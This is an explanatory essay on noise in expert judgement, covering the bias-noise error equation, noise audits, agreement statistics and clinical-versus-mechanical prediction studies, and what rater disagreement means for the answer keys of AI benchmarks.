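# Noise in Expert Judgement and What It Means for AI Benchmarks

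## What noise is and how it is measured

In the study of judgement, noise is unwanted variation between answers to the same question. For example, two doctors may read the same X-ray differently, or two court judges may give sentences that differ by years for the same facts. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management professor Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term with their book *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021). Medical researchers already knew the phenomenon as inter-rater reliability (how far raters agree with each other) and intra-rater reliability (how far a rater agrees with his or her own earlier answers). The scoping review *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* sorts medical noise under those two headings.

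In this literature, a judge is anyone who makes the judgement under study, such as a doctor, an underwriter, a court judge or someone paid to label data. A case is whatever they judge, for example a patient, a defendant or a test question.

Noise in expert judgement matters for artificial intelligence because developers score their systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. Experts or paid annotators often supply the key. If they disagree, a system can lose marks for an answer that some of them would accept. Estimating how many marks it loses this way requires a measure of the disagreement, and such measures come from older work on human judges.

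### Bias and noise as two parts of error

Kahneman treats judgement as a kind of measurement, with the human mind as the instrument. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, apply the idea to radiation oncology, where doctors must outline a tumour before treating it. If three doctors all leave out the same edge of the tumour, their shared error is bias. If some outlines are too large and others too small, the variation between them is noise, and their average may be about right even though most of the individual outlines are wrong.

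An error is a judgement minus the true value. Bias is the average error, and noise is the variability of the errors, by convention their standard deviation. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony gives the example of a kitchen renovation, which people tend to think will go faster than it does. To put numbers on it, suppose three people guess 5, 7 and 9 weeks and the job takes 10. Their errors are −5, −3 and −1 weeks, so the bias is −3 weeks. The errors differ from that average by −2, 0 and +2 weeks. The average of the squared differences is 8/3, or about 2.67, and the noise is its square root, about 1.6 weeks.

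Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that "bias" can mean either an average error or a psychological mechanism inside one person, such as optimism. A psychological bias doesn't always produce an average error. If everyone is optimistic about kitchens, the group's average guess is too low. If half are optimists and half are pessimists, their errors may cancel in the average and appear as scatter instead. This is why Wahid and colleagues count psychological biases as a source of both noise and bias. From here on, "bias" means the average error.

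The two quantities combine in what Kahneman and his co-authors call the error equation:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Mean squared error is the average of the squared errors. For the kitchen it is (25 + 9 + 1)/3, or 11.67, and bias² + noise² is 9 + 2.67, which is also 11.67. The two are equal because each person's error is the bias plus that person's own deviation from it. The square of that error is bias², plus deviation², plus twice the bias times the deviation. Since the bias is the average error, the deviations average to zero, and the last term disappears when you average over everyone. This result doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve, and it doesn't depend on how the judges reached their answers.

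In the conversation with Nesterak, Kahneman called the equation "completely trivial" but also extremely important, because it shows that reducing noise² by one unit improves accuracy exactly as much as reducing bias² by one unit. Bias is the bigger problem in the kitchen example. Kahneman suspected that noise is the bigger problem in many real settings, though this can't be determined from the equation alone.

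Using mean squared error is a choice to count large errors much more than small ones and to treat an overshoot and an undershoot of the same size as equally bad. This is a fair first approximation for insurance pricing. As Kahneman explained on Hidden Brain's *Our Noisy Minds*, a quote that is too high loses the client to a competitor, and one that is too low brings in business at a loss. When one direction of error is much worse than the other, as when missing a cancer is worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, the arithmetic still holds, but mean squared error is not quite what people want to minimise.

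### Why noise can be measured without the right answer

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, describe four teams at a shooting range. The first team's shots cluster tightly on the bull's-eye, and the second's cluster just as tightly but off to one side. The third team's shots are scattered widely around the centre, and the fourth's are both scattered and off-centre. From the back of the targets, where the holes show but the bull's-eye doesn't, anyone can still see which teams' shots were scattered but can't tell which of the two tight clusters was accurate.

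Every judge of a case is estimating the same true value, so subtracting it from each judgement shifts them all by the same amount and leaves the spread unchanged. The three kitchen guesses therefore have a standard deviation of 1.6 weeks however long the work takes. Their bias is −3 weeks if the work takes 10 weeks and zero if it takes 7, so nobody can calculate it until the work is finished.

Noise can be measured without knowing the true answer. This is a large practical advantage, since for many judgements the truth becomes known late or not at all. The amount of noise also sets a minimum for the error. If the judges of a case have a noise variance of 2.67, their mean squared error is at least 2.67, whatever the true answer is. It doesn't set a maximum, because judges who agree perfectly may all be right or may all be wrong by the same amount.

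The floor holds only if the case has one right answer and the judges ought to converge on it. The word "unwanted" in the definition of noise expresses this assumption. Sibony gives the example of two doctors who diagnose the same patient differently, at least one of whom must be wrong. Kahneman's counterexample, to Nesterak, was film reviewing, where nobody wants every critic to write the same review. A standard deviation can't distinguish the two situations, so somebody has to decide beforehand that the variation is a fault. Kahneman's usual criterion was organisational. A hospital or an insurer wants its employees to judge consistently, and its clients haven't agreed to a lottery over which employee they get. Much of the later dispute about noise is over how widely that criterion applies.

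Because noise is defined as a spread, it cannot be seen in a single judgement. A judge's harsh sentence might be an error or might be right, and calling it "noisy" means only that sentences of its type vary.

### Level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise

A system such as a court or an underwriting department handles many cases, and the cases really do differ. So the total noise of a system, or system noise, has to come from comparing judges within each case and then averaging over the cases. Take three court judges who each pass sentence, in years, on the same three defendants:

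| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 2 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Judge B | 1 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Judge C | 3 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Case average | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 |

The columns give the system noise. In Case 1, the sentences differ from their average of 2 by 0, −1 and +1, which gives a variance of 2/3. The variance is 8/3 in Case 2 and 2/3 in Case 3. The average of the three variances, 4/3, is the system noise variance, and its square root, about 1.15 years, is the system noise.

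Part of the noise arises because some judges are harsher on average than others. The judges' average sentences are 4, 5 and 6 years, which have a variance of 2/3. The square root of that variance, 0.82 years, is the level noise.

To find the rest, predict each sentence from the case's average and the judge's general leaning. Judge A is a year more lenient than the bench as a whole, so A "should" give 1, 4 and 7. A actually gives 2, 3 and 7, which leaves +1, −1 and 0 unexplained. Judge B, whose leaning is zero, has leftovers of −1, 0 and +1, and Judge C, a year harsher than the bench, has 0, +1 and −1. Six of the nine leftovers have a square of one and the others are zero, so their average square is 6/9, or 2/3. This is the pattern noise variance. It measures how judges respond differently to particular cases once their overall severity is out of the way. The pieces fit together exactly:

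system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

or 4/3 = 2/3 + 2/3. Only the squares add up. The noises themselves are 0.82, 0.82 and 1.15 years.

Judge B shows why pattern noise is easy to miss. B's average sentence equals the bench's average, so a court administrator who compared only averages would find nothing odd, even though B gives the first defendant a year less than the bench's average for that case and the third a year more.

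The case averages of 2, 5 and 8 years have a variance of 6, far more than the total noise variance of 4/3. The variance between cases is not noise, because the third crime is presumably worse than the first. A court that gave all three defendants five years would have no noise, but its sentences would be absurd because they ignored the differences between the crimes. Adding the 6 to the 4/3 gives 22/3, the variance of all nine sentences taken together.

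Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, compute system noise over the whole grid of judges and cases, which mixes differences between cases with disagreement between judges. On the sentencing table, that method would give 2.7 years of noise instead of 1.15, mostly because the crimes differ. Kejriwal and colleagues noticed a related problem with pattern noise, which they first define as the spread between the average labels of different questions. If all the annotators agree that 60 of 100 sentences are plausible and the other 40 are not, this measure is 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though nobody disagrees. Noise figures from different audits are therefore hard to compare without checking the formulas.

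(Three judges and three cases are also far too few for a real estimate. With so few cases, each judge's average picks up some pattern noise, and statisticians who treat the judges as a sample from a larger bench correct for this.)

Pattern noise has two sources of its own:

pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Stable pattern noise comes from lasting differences in how judges react to features of a case. A court judge may be tough in general but consistently soft on white-collar crime. Occasion noise comes from things that change from day to day, such as fatigue, mood or time pressure. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein note that when software developers estimated the completion time of the same task on two separate days, each developer's two estimates differed by 71% on average.

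A single round of judgements can't separate these two sources. An auditor has to put the same case before the same judge twice, preferably without the judge noticing. If every judge in the table gave a second sentence exactly one year longer or shorter than the first, the occasion noise variance would be half the squared difference, or 1/2, because both sentences contain occasion noise. The pattern variance is 2/3, so the stable part would be only 1/6. In real data, a bad mood that lasts all afternoon raises every sentence a judge passes in that time, so in a one-day study it would look like level noise.

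The book tentatively concludes that pattern noise is usually larger than level noise, and that most pattern noise is stable. It allows for clear exceptions, including asylum decisions, where it predicts that level noise will dominate.

### The insurance company audit

Kahneman's interest in noise began at an insurance company that wanted to know whether its underwriters, who set the price of policies, all worked in the same way. The resulting study is the best-known example of a noise audit, in which many people independently judge the same cases.

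The company's own staff wrote the cases. Kahneman thought the managers accepted the results because this made them see the experiment as their own, as he said on People I (Mostly) Admire, a podcast by the economist Steven Levitt, his former business partner. The cases described the sort of client these specialists priced every day, and the policies were large ones covering financial firms against fraud, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (2018). About 50 underwriters read the same cases, and each wrote down a premium in dollars. The answers had to be numbers because two underwriters who both call a risk "moderate" may have very different prices in mind.

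The participants also had to answer separately. The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit*, a practical guide, advises organisers to tell participants that the exercise is a study of decision making, promise them anonymity, and have them all work at the same time but apart. Kahneman told Levitt a story that shows what happens otherwise. Readers of university applicants' essays wrote their grade on the front page before passing the essay to a colleague. A consultant suggested writing it on the back, where the next reader wouldn't see it. The staff replied that they had stopped doing that because it led to too much disagreement.

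The company's executives also had to estimate how much the premiums set by two randomly chosen underwriters would differ, as a percentage of the average of the two. *How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021) reports that they answered about 10%, which was also the median answer when Kahneman and colleagues put a similar question to 828 senior executives in various industries.

The median difference between underwriters turned out to be 55%. For claims adjusters, who decide what the company pays out, it was 43%.

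The story is often told with two example premiums, $9,500 a year from one underwriter and $16,700 from another. The difference of $7,200 is 55% of their $13,100 average, so this is the typical pair, and half of all pairs were further apart. The executives' 10% would have meant a pair like $12,445 and $13,755. Insurance Thought Leadership, a trade publication, wrongly presents the $9,500 and $16,700 premiums as more extreme than the typical result. It also describes the 55% as the gap between high and low prices, but the measure compares two underwriters drawn at random.

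The percentage also gives a rough value for noise in the error equation. If judgements follow a bell curve, the median gap between two randomly chosen judges is about 0.95 standard deviations, so a median gap of 55% means that noise is somewhat more than half the average premium. Premiums are unlikely to follow a bell curve closely, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

Kahneman gave different figures in different interviews. On Conversations with Tyler in 2018, he said 50% for underwriters and around 58% for claims adjusters; on Levitt's podcast in 2021, he said roughly 50% for both. The book's figures, 55% and 43%, are presumably the considered ones, and every version is several times what the executives expected. There seems to be no public dataset behind any of them. The interviews and reviews give summary percentages without naming the company or pointing to the premiums themselves,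 so an outsider can't recompute the median or check whether one unusual case drove it. Estimates of what the noise cost vary even more, from hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which strategy+business quotes from the book, to over a billion, which Kahneman told Levitt. Both come from the firm's own executives. Sibony described a similar result in McKinsey Quarterly, from an exercise at an investment firm where analysts valued one business from the same accounts and any two of them differed by 44% on average.

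The headline figure combines level noise and pattern noise, although an audit with several cases can separate them. If each underwriter saw each file only once, the audit can't isolate occasion noise. The figure also doesn't measure bias, because nobody knew the right premium, and the underwriters could all have been charging too little.

### Agreement, chance and reliability

Premiums and prison terms are numbers, so a standard deviation can measure their noise. Many other judgements are categories, such as "tumour" or "no tumour", and "plausible" or "implausible". For these, researchers usually report a measure of agreement.

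Percent agreement is the simplest measure. It is the percentage of cases on which two judges give the same answer. Suppose two radiologists read the same 100 scans. Both call 5 scans diseased and 85 healthy, and they disagree on the other 10, with each radiologist calling a different 5 diseased. Their percent agreement is 90%.

The two radiologists agree on 90% of the scans, but each calls only 10 scans in 100 diseased. If they assigned labels at random at that rate, they would agree on "diseased" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and on "healthy" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), or 82% in total. Chance-corrected agreement measures how far the judges exceed this level, as a share of the most they could exceed it by. Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic for two judges, is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. For the radiologists that is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1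 − 0.82), or 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha works on the same principle and also handles larger panels, missing answers and numerical scales. On these scans it gives 0.45.

Suppose a second pair of radiologists reads a different mix of 100 scans. They agree that 45 are diseased and 45 are healthy, and they disagree on the other 10, with each radiologist calling five of those diseased. Their percent agreement is 90% again, but chance would now give only 50%, so kappa rises to 0.80. It is debatable whether the second pair is better, because kappa drops when one answer is rare, even if the readers are just as careful. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the base rates.

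Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between cases. In the sentencing table, the variance between case averages is 6 and the noise variance is 4/3, so the reliability of a single judge's sentence is 6 / (6 + 4/3), or about 0.82. According to Sibony's account of performance reviews in McKinsey Quarterly, only about a quarter of a rating relates to how the employee performed, which would be a much lower reliability of around 0.25.

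Like kappa, reliability depends on the cases as well as the judges. Suppose the three defendants had committed more similar crimes, with average sentences of 4, 5 and 6 years, and the judges had disagreed exactly as before. The noise variance would still be 4/3, but the real variance would fall from 6 to 2/3, and reliability would fall from 0.82 to 0.33. A study with very mixed cases can therefore find high reliability for judges who would have low reliability on cases that are much alike.

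### Three kinds of ground truth

All of these statistics compare judges with each other. Measuring the accuracy of a person or a machine requires a standard to compare them with. AI researchers usually call this standard ground truth, meaning the answers against which a benchmark scores a system. These answers come from quite different sources.

Sometimes judgments can be compared with a measured outcome, such as a kitchen taking 10 weeks to finish or a company going bankrupt. Bias can then be measured as well as noise, but the measurement may not capture what people care about. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Try to Design an Approach to Making a Judgment*, Kahneman gives the example of predicting where crime happens by using arrests as the measure. Arrests are racially skewed, so a system that predicted them perfectly would reproduce the skew. Some outcomes can't be observed even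 in principle. A doctor who prefers one treatment to another is predicting that it will turn out better, but the patient gets only one of them, so nobody ever sees how the other would have gone.

Some problems have checkable answers, such as a sum, a formal proof, or a computer program that must pass a set of tests. Finding the answer may take great skill, but two competent people who follow the procedure for checking it should get the same result, so the check depends little on expert opinion.

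Often the reference answer is expert agreement: a majority vote, an average, or a verdict the panel reaches after discussion. It serves as the reference when no outcome or procedure can settle the question, such as how severe a symptom is or how good an essay is. Even a biopsy, which looks like a measured outcome, depends on a pathologist reading the slide, and pathologists disagree too.

Averaging experts' judgements reduces noise. If their errors are independent, the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of judges, so four judges halve it. Averaging 12 underwriters would leave just under a third of the noise, though Kahneman said on Conversations with Tyler that it would eliminate the noise and leave only the bias. He was right that the bias would remain, because an average keeps every error that the experts share. Scoring against expert agreement treats the panel's consensus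 as the correct answer, so the panel's measured bias is zero by construction, and a newcomer who is right where the panel is wrong loses points.

Kejriwal and colleagues discuss a benchmark of everyday social reasoning on which people score 90% or lower. Its answer key came from other people's labels. The researchers doubt that a typical person is wrong on the remaining tenth of the questions, because they ask about ordinary situations and require no special training. People may simply disagree about the answers.

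## The case that noise is error and that rules should replace noisy judgement

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein think that noise in professional judgement is error, and that organisations should take it as seriously as bias. A prison sentence or a diagnosis should depend only on the case. When it also depends on who was on duty, some people get the wrong answer, even if nobody can tell which ones. In *Noise* they compare this to two lotteries, one for which judge you get and another for whether that judge is having a good day.

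A formula that always gives the same output for the same input has no occasion noise, and an organisation that uses one formula for everybody has no level or pattern noise either. Psychologists call this mechanical prediction, as opposed to clinical prediction, where an expert weighs the information in his or her head. But a formula can be consistently wrong, so the case for rules also depends on the claim that experts' own judgement usually adds less accuracy than its noise takes away. Psychologists have been testing that claim since the 1950s.

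### Federal judges and the same 16 defendants

Perhaps the best evidence of how noisy a profession can be comes from American courts. In *Sentence Decisionmaking*, Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) asked federal district judges across the United States to decide sentences in 16 invented cases. Interviewers visited 264 judges in their chambers in autumn 1979, and the main analysis covers 208 of them. Each case was a card listing seven facts, including the crime (bank robbery or fraud), the offender's age and criminal record, and the amount of money involved. The judges could impose any mix of prison, supervision and fines, and had to give any prison term as the time they wanted the offender to actually serve.

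The average prison term was seven years. Differences between the cases accounted for 45% of the variance in prison terms, differences between the judges' averages for 21%, and judges' differing responses to particular cases for the remaining 34%. The last two shares are level noise and pattern noise. Clancy and colleagues don't convert them into years, but they do publish the sums of squares, and dividing those by the 3,328 sentences (208 judges times 16 cases) gives the variances:

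| | Sum of squares | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between cases | 49,735 | 14.9 | 3.9 years |
| Level noise | 23,916 | 7.2 | 2.7 years |
| Pattern noise | 37,985 | 11.4 | 3.4 years |
| System noise (level and pattern) | 61,901 | 18.6 | 4.3 years |

A system noise of 4.3 years is very large when the average sentence is seven years. If sentences followed a bell curve, two judges would differ by more than about four years on the same defendant half the time. This figure is rough because sentences can't be shorter than zero and so don't follow a bell curve closely. The reliability of a single judge's sentence is about 0.45. Kahneman and his co-authors point out that the judges were unanimous on whether to imprison in only three of the 16 cases, and that one judge gave 15 years to a defendant whose average sentence was 1.1 years.

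Pattern noise is larger than level noise here, as the book expects in most systems. Each judge sentenced each defendant only once, so the 3.4 years include any occasion noise. But a good part of the pattern is clearly stable, since about a third of it comes from one disagreement over how serious bank robbery is compared with fraud. The judges also disagreed about what the sentences were for. A majority named the same main purpose in only three of the 16 cases, and judges who wanted to keep the offender off the streets tended to give longer terms than those who hoped for rehabilitation. Among the 116 judges who answered all the background questions, views on punishment, political ideology and region together accounted for about 40% of the variance in average prison terms.

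Clancy and colleagues concluded that the disparities "are not random events". This is consistent with calling them noise in Kahneman's sense, because even if each judge's philosophy of punishment is coherent and sincerely held, which judge a defendant gets is a matter of luck.

The exact figures may not hold for real cases. The judges saw only seven facts about each case, far fewer than they would learn in a real one, and may have filled in the gaps differently. Clancy and colleagues accept that more information might have reduced the disagreement, though they cite earlier research suggesting that sentencing decisions rest on only about five factors. They also built the cases from extreme values, such as no arrests or twelve, and less than $1,000 or more than $100,000. That increases the variance between cases, so reliability on an ordinary docket could be lower than 0.45. Most importantly,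 the disagreement counts as error only if you accept that equal cases should get equal sentences.

### Doctors' readings

Most people find it easier to accept that a diagnosis has a right answer. One study that *Noise* cites compared radiologists' readings of mammograms with whether the women had breast cancer. Some radiologists missed no cancers and others missed half. The share of healthy women they wrongly flagged ranged from 1% to 64%.

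These alarming ranges describe the most extreme readers rather than a typical pair, and they mix differences in skill with differences in caution. A radiologist who flags almost everyone will miss very few cancers but raise many false alarms. Such caution is much like the harshness of a severe judge, and a hospital could reduce the differences by having its radiologists agree on a threshold for flagging. In another study in the book, two psychiatrists independently diagnosed 426 patients in state hospitals and agreed on the illness in only half the cases. Correcting for chance agreement would lower that figure.

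Some of the trouble seems to arise when doctors combine useful observations into a single judgement. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors recorded several features of each biopsy and then rated its overall severity. All the patients later died, and the ratings had virtually no correlation with how long each had lived. Yet a statistical formula that used the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival.

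### Clinicians against formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl made this kind of comparison famous with his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He reviewed studies in which clinicians and statistical formulas had predicted the same outcomes, and the formulas did at least as well in almost all of them. About ten years later, according to Dawes, Meehl knew of only one study in which the clinicians had predicted better, and the psychologist Lewis Goldberg promptly disputed it.

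*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) drew on 136 comparisons and found the mechanical method "almost invariably equal to or superior" to the clinical one. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the standard source for the size of the advantage, pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. Mechanical prediction was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

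Ten per cent is a modest lead, and in more than half of the studies the formula had no substantial lead at all. People who cite this literature sometimes overstate the formulas' advantage. The record is still impressive because experts so rarely came out ahead. A tie also favours the formula in practice, because a formula costs almost nothing to run and an expert's time is expensive.

These comparisons usually concern cases where both sides have the same information and it can be turned into numbers. They are less informative about a doctor who can order another test or ask the patient another question.

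### Why a formula fitted to a judge can beat the judge

A formula fitted only to an expert's own judgements can be more accurate than that expert. This is much more surprising than an expert losing to a formula fitted to hundreds of known outcomes, since few experts get feedback that good.

To build a formula that imitates a clinician, you ask the clinician to judge many patients from the same set of numerical cues, such as test scores. You then use regression, a standard statistical method, to find the weights for the cues that best reproduce the clinician's judgements. The result is a weighted sum, for example twice the first score plus the second minus half the third. The regression doesn't use any data on what happened to the patients. You then use the formula in place of the clinician.

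Psychologists explain the result with the lens model, which treats the cues as a lens through which the judge sees the outcome. The lens model equation is:

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- r is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judgements and the outcomes.
- G, or matching, is the correlation between the weighted sum that best predicts the judge and the weighted sum that best predicts the outcome. It is high if the judge gives the cues roughly the right relative weights.
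- Rₑ is the predictability of the outcome, meaning how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts it.
- Rₛ is the consistency of the judge, meaning how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judgements.
- C is the correlation between the two residuals, which are the parts of the judgement and of the outcome that the weighted sums leave unexplained.

The equation comes from splitting both the judgement and the outcome into a weighted sum of the cues and a residual. Regression guarantees that the residuals don't correlate with any of the cues, so neither weighted sum can correlate with either residual. The judgement can therefore track the outcome only if the two sums correlate with each other (G) or the two residuals do (C). The R terms and the square roots express how much of the judgement and the outcome each part makes up.

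Suppose matching is 0.8, the predictability of the outcome is 0.6, the judge's consistency is 0.75, and the residual contains nothing valid, so that C is zero. The judge's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.75, or 0.36. If the formula replaces the judge, it follows the judge's policy perfectly, so consistency rises to 1 and accuracy to 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. The formula includes the judge's mistakes about the cues, but it is more accurate because it applies the same policy every time.

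The residual can also contain real insight, which the formula discards. The judge may notice that two symptoms together mean more than their sum, or may know something that isn't among the cues. In the example, the judge would match the formula if C were about 0.23 and beat it if C were higher. Only measurements of C can show which case is more common.

"Consistency" is a slightly misleading name for Rₛ, because a judge who faithfully followed a complicated rule would have a low Rₛ but no occasion noise. The equation also does not capture level noise, because adding two years to every sentence would not change the correlation between a court judge's sentences and any outcome. So the success of these formulas is evidence mainly about pattern noise. If a hospital replaced each doctor with a formula that models that doctor, the formulas would still disagree with one another, and only a single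 formula for everybody would remove the system noise.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested the idea on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had judged the same 861 psychiatric patients, from seven hospitals and clinics, on how likely they were to be psychotic rather than neurotic. The psychologists saw only each patient's profile on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire that gives 11 scores. Meehl had picked this task because clinicians believed that the answer lay in the pattern of the scores, which a simple weighted sum ought to miss. The correlations with the patients' actual diagnoses were:

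| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Least accurate psychologist | 0.14 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical formula fitted to a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average judgement of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Formula based on known diagnoses | 0.44 |

The formula was more accurate than the psychologist it imitated in 25 of the 29 comparisons. When Goldberg fitted each formula to a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, it was still more accurate 72% of the time. The formula at the bottom of the table adds three of the MMPI scores and subtracts two others, and it did better than all 29 psychologists.

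The gain from 0.28 to 0.31 is small, and the lens model equation shows why. For the typical psychologist, matching was 0.68, predictability 0.46, consistency 0.77 and C 0.08. Perfect consistency raised accuracy by about 0.07, but discarding the residual lowered it by about 0.05, because the residual contained some valid insight. The psychologists were right to think they saw something in the profiles beyond a weighted sum, but their inconsistency lowered their accuracy slightly more than this insight raised it.

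Averaging the psychologists' judgements worked better than modelling each psychologist separately. An average reduces noise and keeps whatever insight the judges share. A formula fitted to the average did slightly worse than the average itself (0.33 against 0.35). Someone who wants less noise can therefore average judgements instead of using a formula, if they can pay for enough judges, of whom there were 29 here.

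Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected lens model results from 78 papers, covering 259 judgement tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. The judges' accuracy averaged 0.55, and the formulas fitted to them would have scored 0.64. C averaged only 0.05. This is the broadest evidence that residuals contain little of value, though it somewhat understates what experts know. Many of the tasks were laboratory exercises, and Karelaia and Hogarth assumed C was zero where an experimental paper didn't report it. C averaged 0.03 in tasks where the experimenter supplied the cues, but 0.13 where people had to find or assess the cues themselves, as professionals usually do. Those judges were presumably using information that the researchers hadn't written down.

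The result can also depend on how carefully researchers build the formula. Dawes knew of one published exception, a study in which 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers judged 74% of the firms correctly, and the formulas fitted to their judgements got 72% right. Goldberg then noticed that some ratios had very lopsided distributions. When he rescaled those ratios and refitted the formulas, 72% of the formulas were more accurate than the officers they modelled.

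### Equal weights and random weights

If experts lose accuracy mainly by applying their weights inconsistently, then the exact weights may not matter much. Dawes took this idea further than anyone before him. He called a formula "improper" if its weights were not chosen to best fit the outcomes. They might instead come from a model of a judge, or all be equal.

His main example was admission to graduate school in psychology at the University of Oregon. Professors there had rated 111 students a few years after admission. The admissions committee's ratings correlated at 0.19 with these later ratings. A formula fitted to test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college had a correlation of 0.38. Giving the same three measures equal weight raised the correlation to 0.48.

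Two problems weaken the comparison with the committee. The committee had changed its rating scale from year to year, so its side of the comparison includes only 23 students. With so few, a correlation of 0.19 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6. The comparison also leaves out the students whom the committee rated lowest, because it had turned them down. Fitted weights pick up chance patterns in the sample, so the good performance of equal weights is unlikely to be only a fluke. Dawes's rule of thumb was that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per cue to do better than equal ones on new cases.

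Another of his examples was a formula for marital happiness, which takes how often a couple have sex and subtracts how often they argue. Of 30 happy couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, adds that researchers should ask couples about their happiness before the counting starts; in one follow-up study, a participant counted first and then decided to get a divorce.

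Dawes still saw a role for experts. He thought people were very good at choosing what to look at but bad at adding it up. Even with equal weights, the formula depends on an expert to pick the cues and say which direction each one points in. Someone has to know, for example, that grades matter and that more arguing is a bad sign.

Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, went further and chose the weights at random. They had records of 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Each candidate had ratings on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication. Psychologists with doctorates had assessed the candidates and combined these ratings in their heads into an overall judgement of how well each one fitted the job. Supervisors later rated the candidates' job performance.

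Yu and Kuncel drew seven random positive weights, applied the same seven to every candidate, and measured how well the result predicted performance. They did this 10,000 times. As a comparison, they also drew new random weights for each candidate, which imitates a judge with no policy at all. The accuracies, as correlations with the supervisors' ratings, were:

| | Company A | Company B, 1980–88 | Company B, 1989–99 |
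|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 231 | 195 | 421 |
| Experts | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| New random weights for each candidate (average) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Same random weights for everyone (average) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best-fitting weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Share of consistent random formulas that beat the experts | 77% | 100% | 100% |

At Company B, all 10,000 random formulas beat the experts in both periods. But neither the experts' judgement nor the plain total was a very good way to choose a manager. If the scores follow bell curves, then for any two candidates from the 1980s group, the one the expert preferred would turn out better about 55% of the time, and the one with the higher plain total about 61% of the time.

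Random weights work because a higher score on any cue predicts a better outcome, and the cues tend to be correlated with each other. Suppose two scores have a correlation of 0.5. If one total weights them equally and another weights the first three times as much as the second, the two totals have a correlation of 0.96 and rank candidates in nearly the same order. The exact choice of weights usually matters little, as long as they are positive and the same for every candidate.

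This is also an indirect test of the residual. The experts departed from any simple total whenever they thought a candidate's particular combination of strengths called for it. If those departures had been mostly insight, a simple total would have done worse than the experts. Instead, it did about as well at Company A and much better at Company B, so the errors in the departures outweighed any insight. The experts did no better than the total even though they may have had more information than the seven ratings, such as résumés and personal contact with the candidates.

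But the experts did beat the constantly changing random weights in every run at Company A, and in 92% and 78% of the runs at Company B. Each company's accuracy figure pools 23 to 30 assessors, all of whom rated too few candidates to be measured separately, so combining harsh and lenient assessors may explain some of the low accuracy. The formulas also depended on ratings of leadership and communication, which are human judgements.

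### Kahneman's advice to use algorithms "whenever possible"

At a conference on the economics of AI in September 2017, Kahneman said that most human errors "are better viewed as random noise" than as bias (published as Kahneman, 2019, *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"*). His main evidence was the formula that beats the clinician it imitates. He drew two practical lessons from it. The first was that "you should replace humans by algorithms whenever possible." He thought even a poor algorithm can beat people, simply because it has no noise. The second was that where replacement isn't possible, people should try to act like an algorithm by following a regular and disciplined process.

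He also argued that a program could go beyond prediction by learning a person's preferences from their choices and then making better choices on their behalf, because it would be free of noise. This was five years before ChatGPT, and the systems he had in mind produced the same output for the same input.

The formula results show that noise reduces accuracy, but not that most error is noise. In Goldberg's data, making the typical psychologist perfectly consistent raised accuracy from 0.28 to 0.31. Averaging the judgements of all 29 psychologists, which removes nearly all of the noise, raised it to 0.35. The formula based on known diagnoses reached 0.44, and noise can't explain the remaining gap. It probably reflects mistakes that the psychologists shared about which scores matter. On this task, then, shared mistakes reduced accuracy at least as much as noise did. Both effects were small compared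 with the unpredictability of the diagnoses, since even the best weighted sum of the MMPI scores explained only about a fifth of the variance.

The program that chooses for you is even harder to assess, because no measured outcome would show whether its choices were better for you. It would remove your inconsistency but keep your persistent mistakes.

The claim that noise matters as much as bias also depends on the error equation, which uses squared error. Suppose one estimator is 4 weeks too low and another is 2 weeks too low. The bias is −3 weeks and the noise is 1 week. Without the noise, both would be 3 weeks too low. The mean squared error would fall from 10 to 9, but the average size of the error would stay at 3 weeks, so someone who pays a fixed price for each week of error would save nothing.

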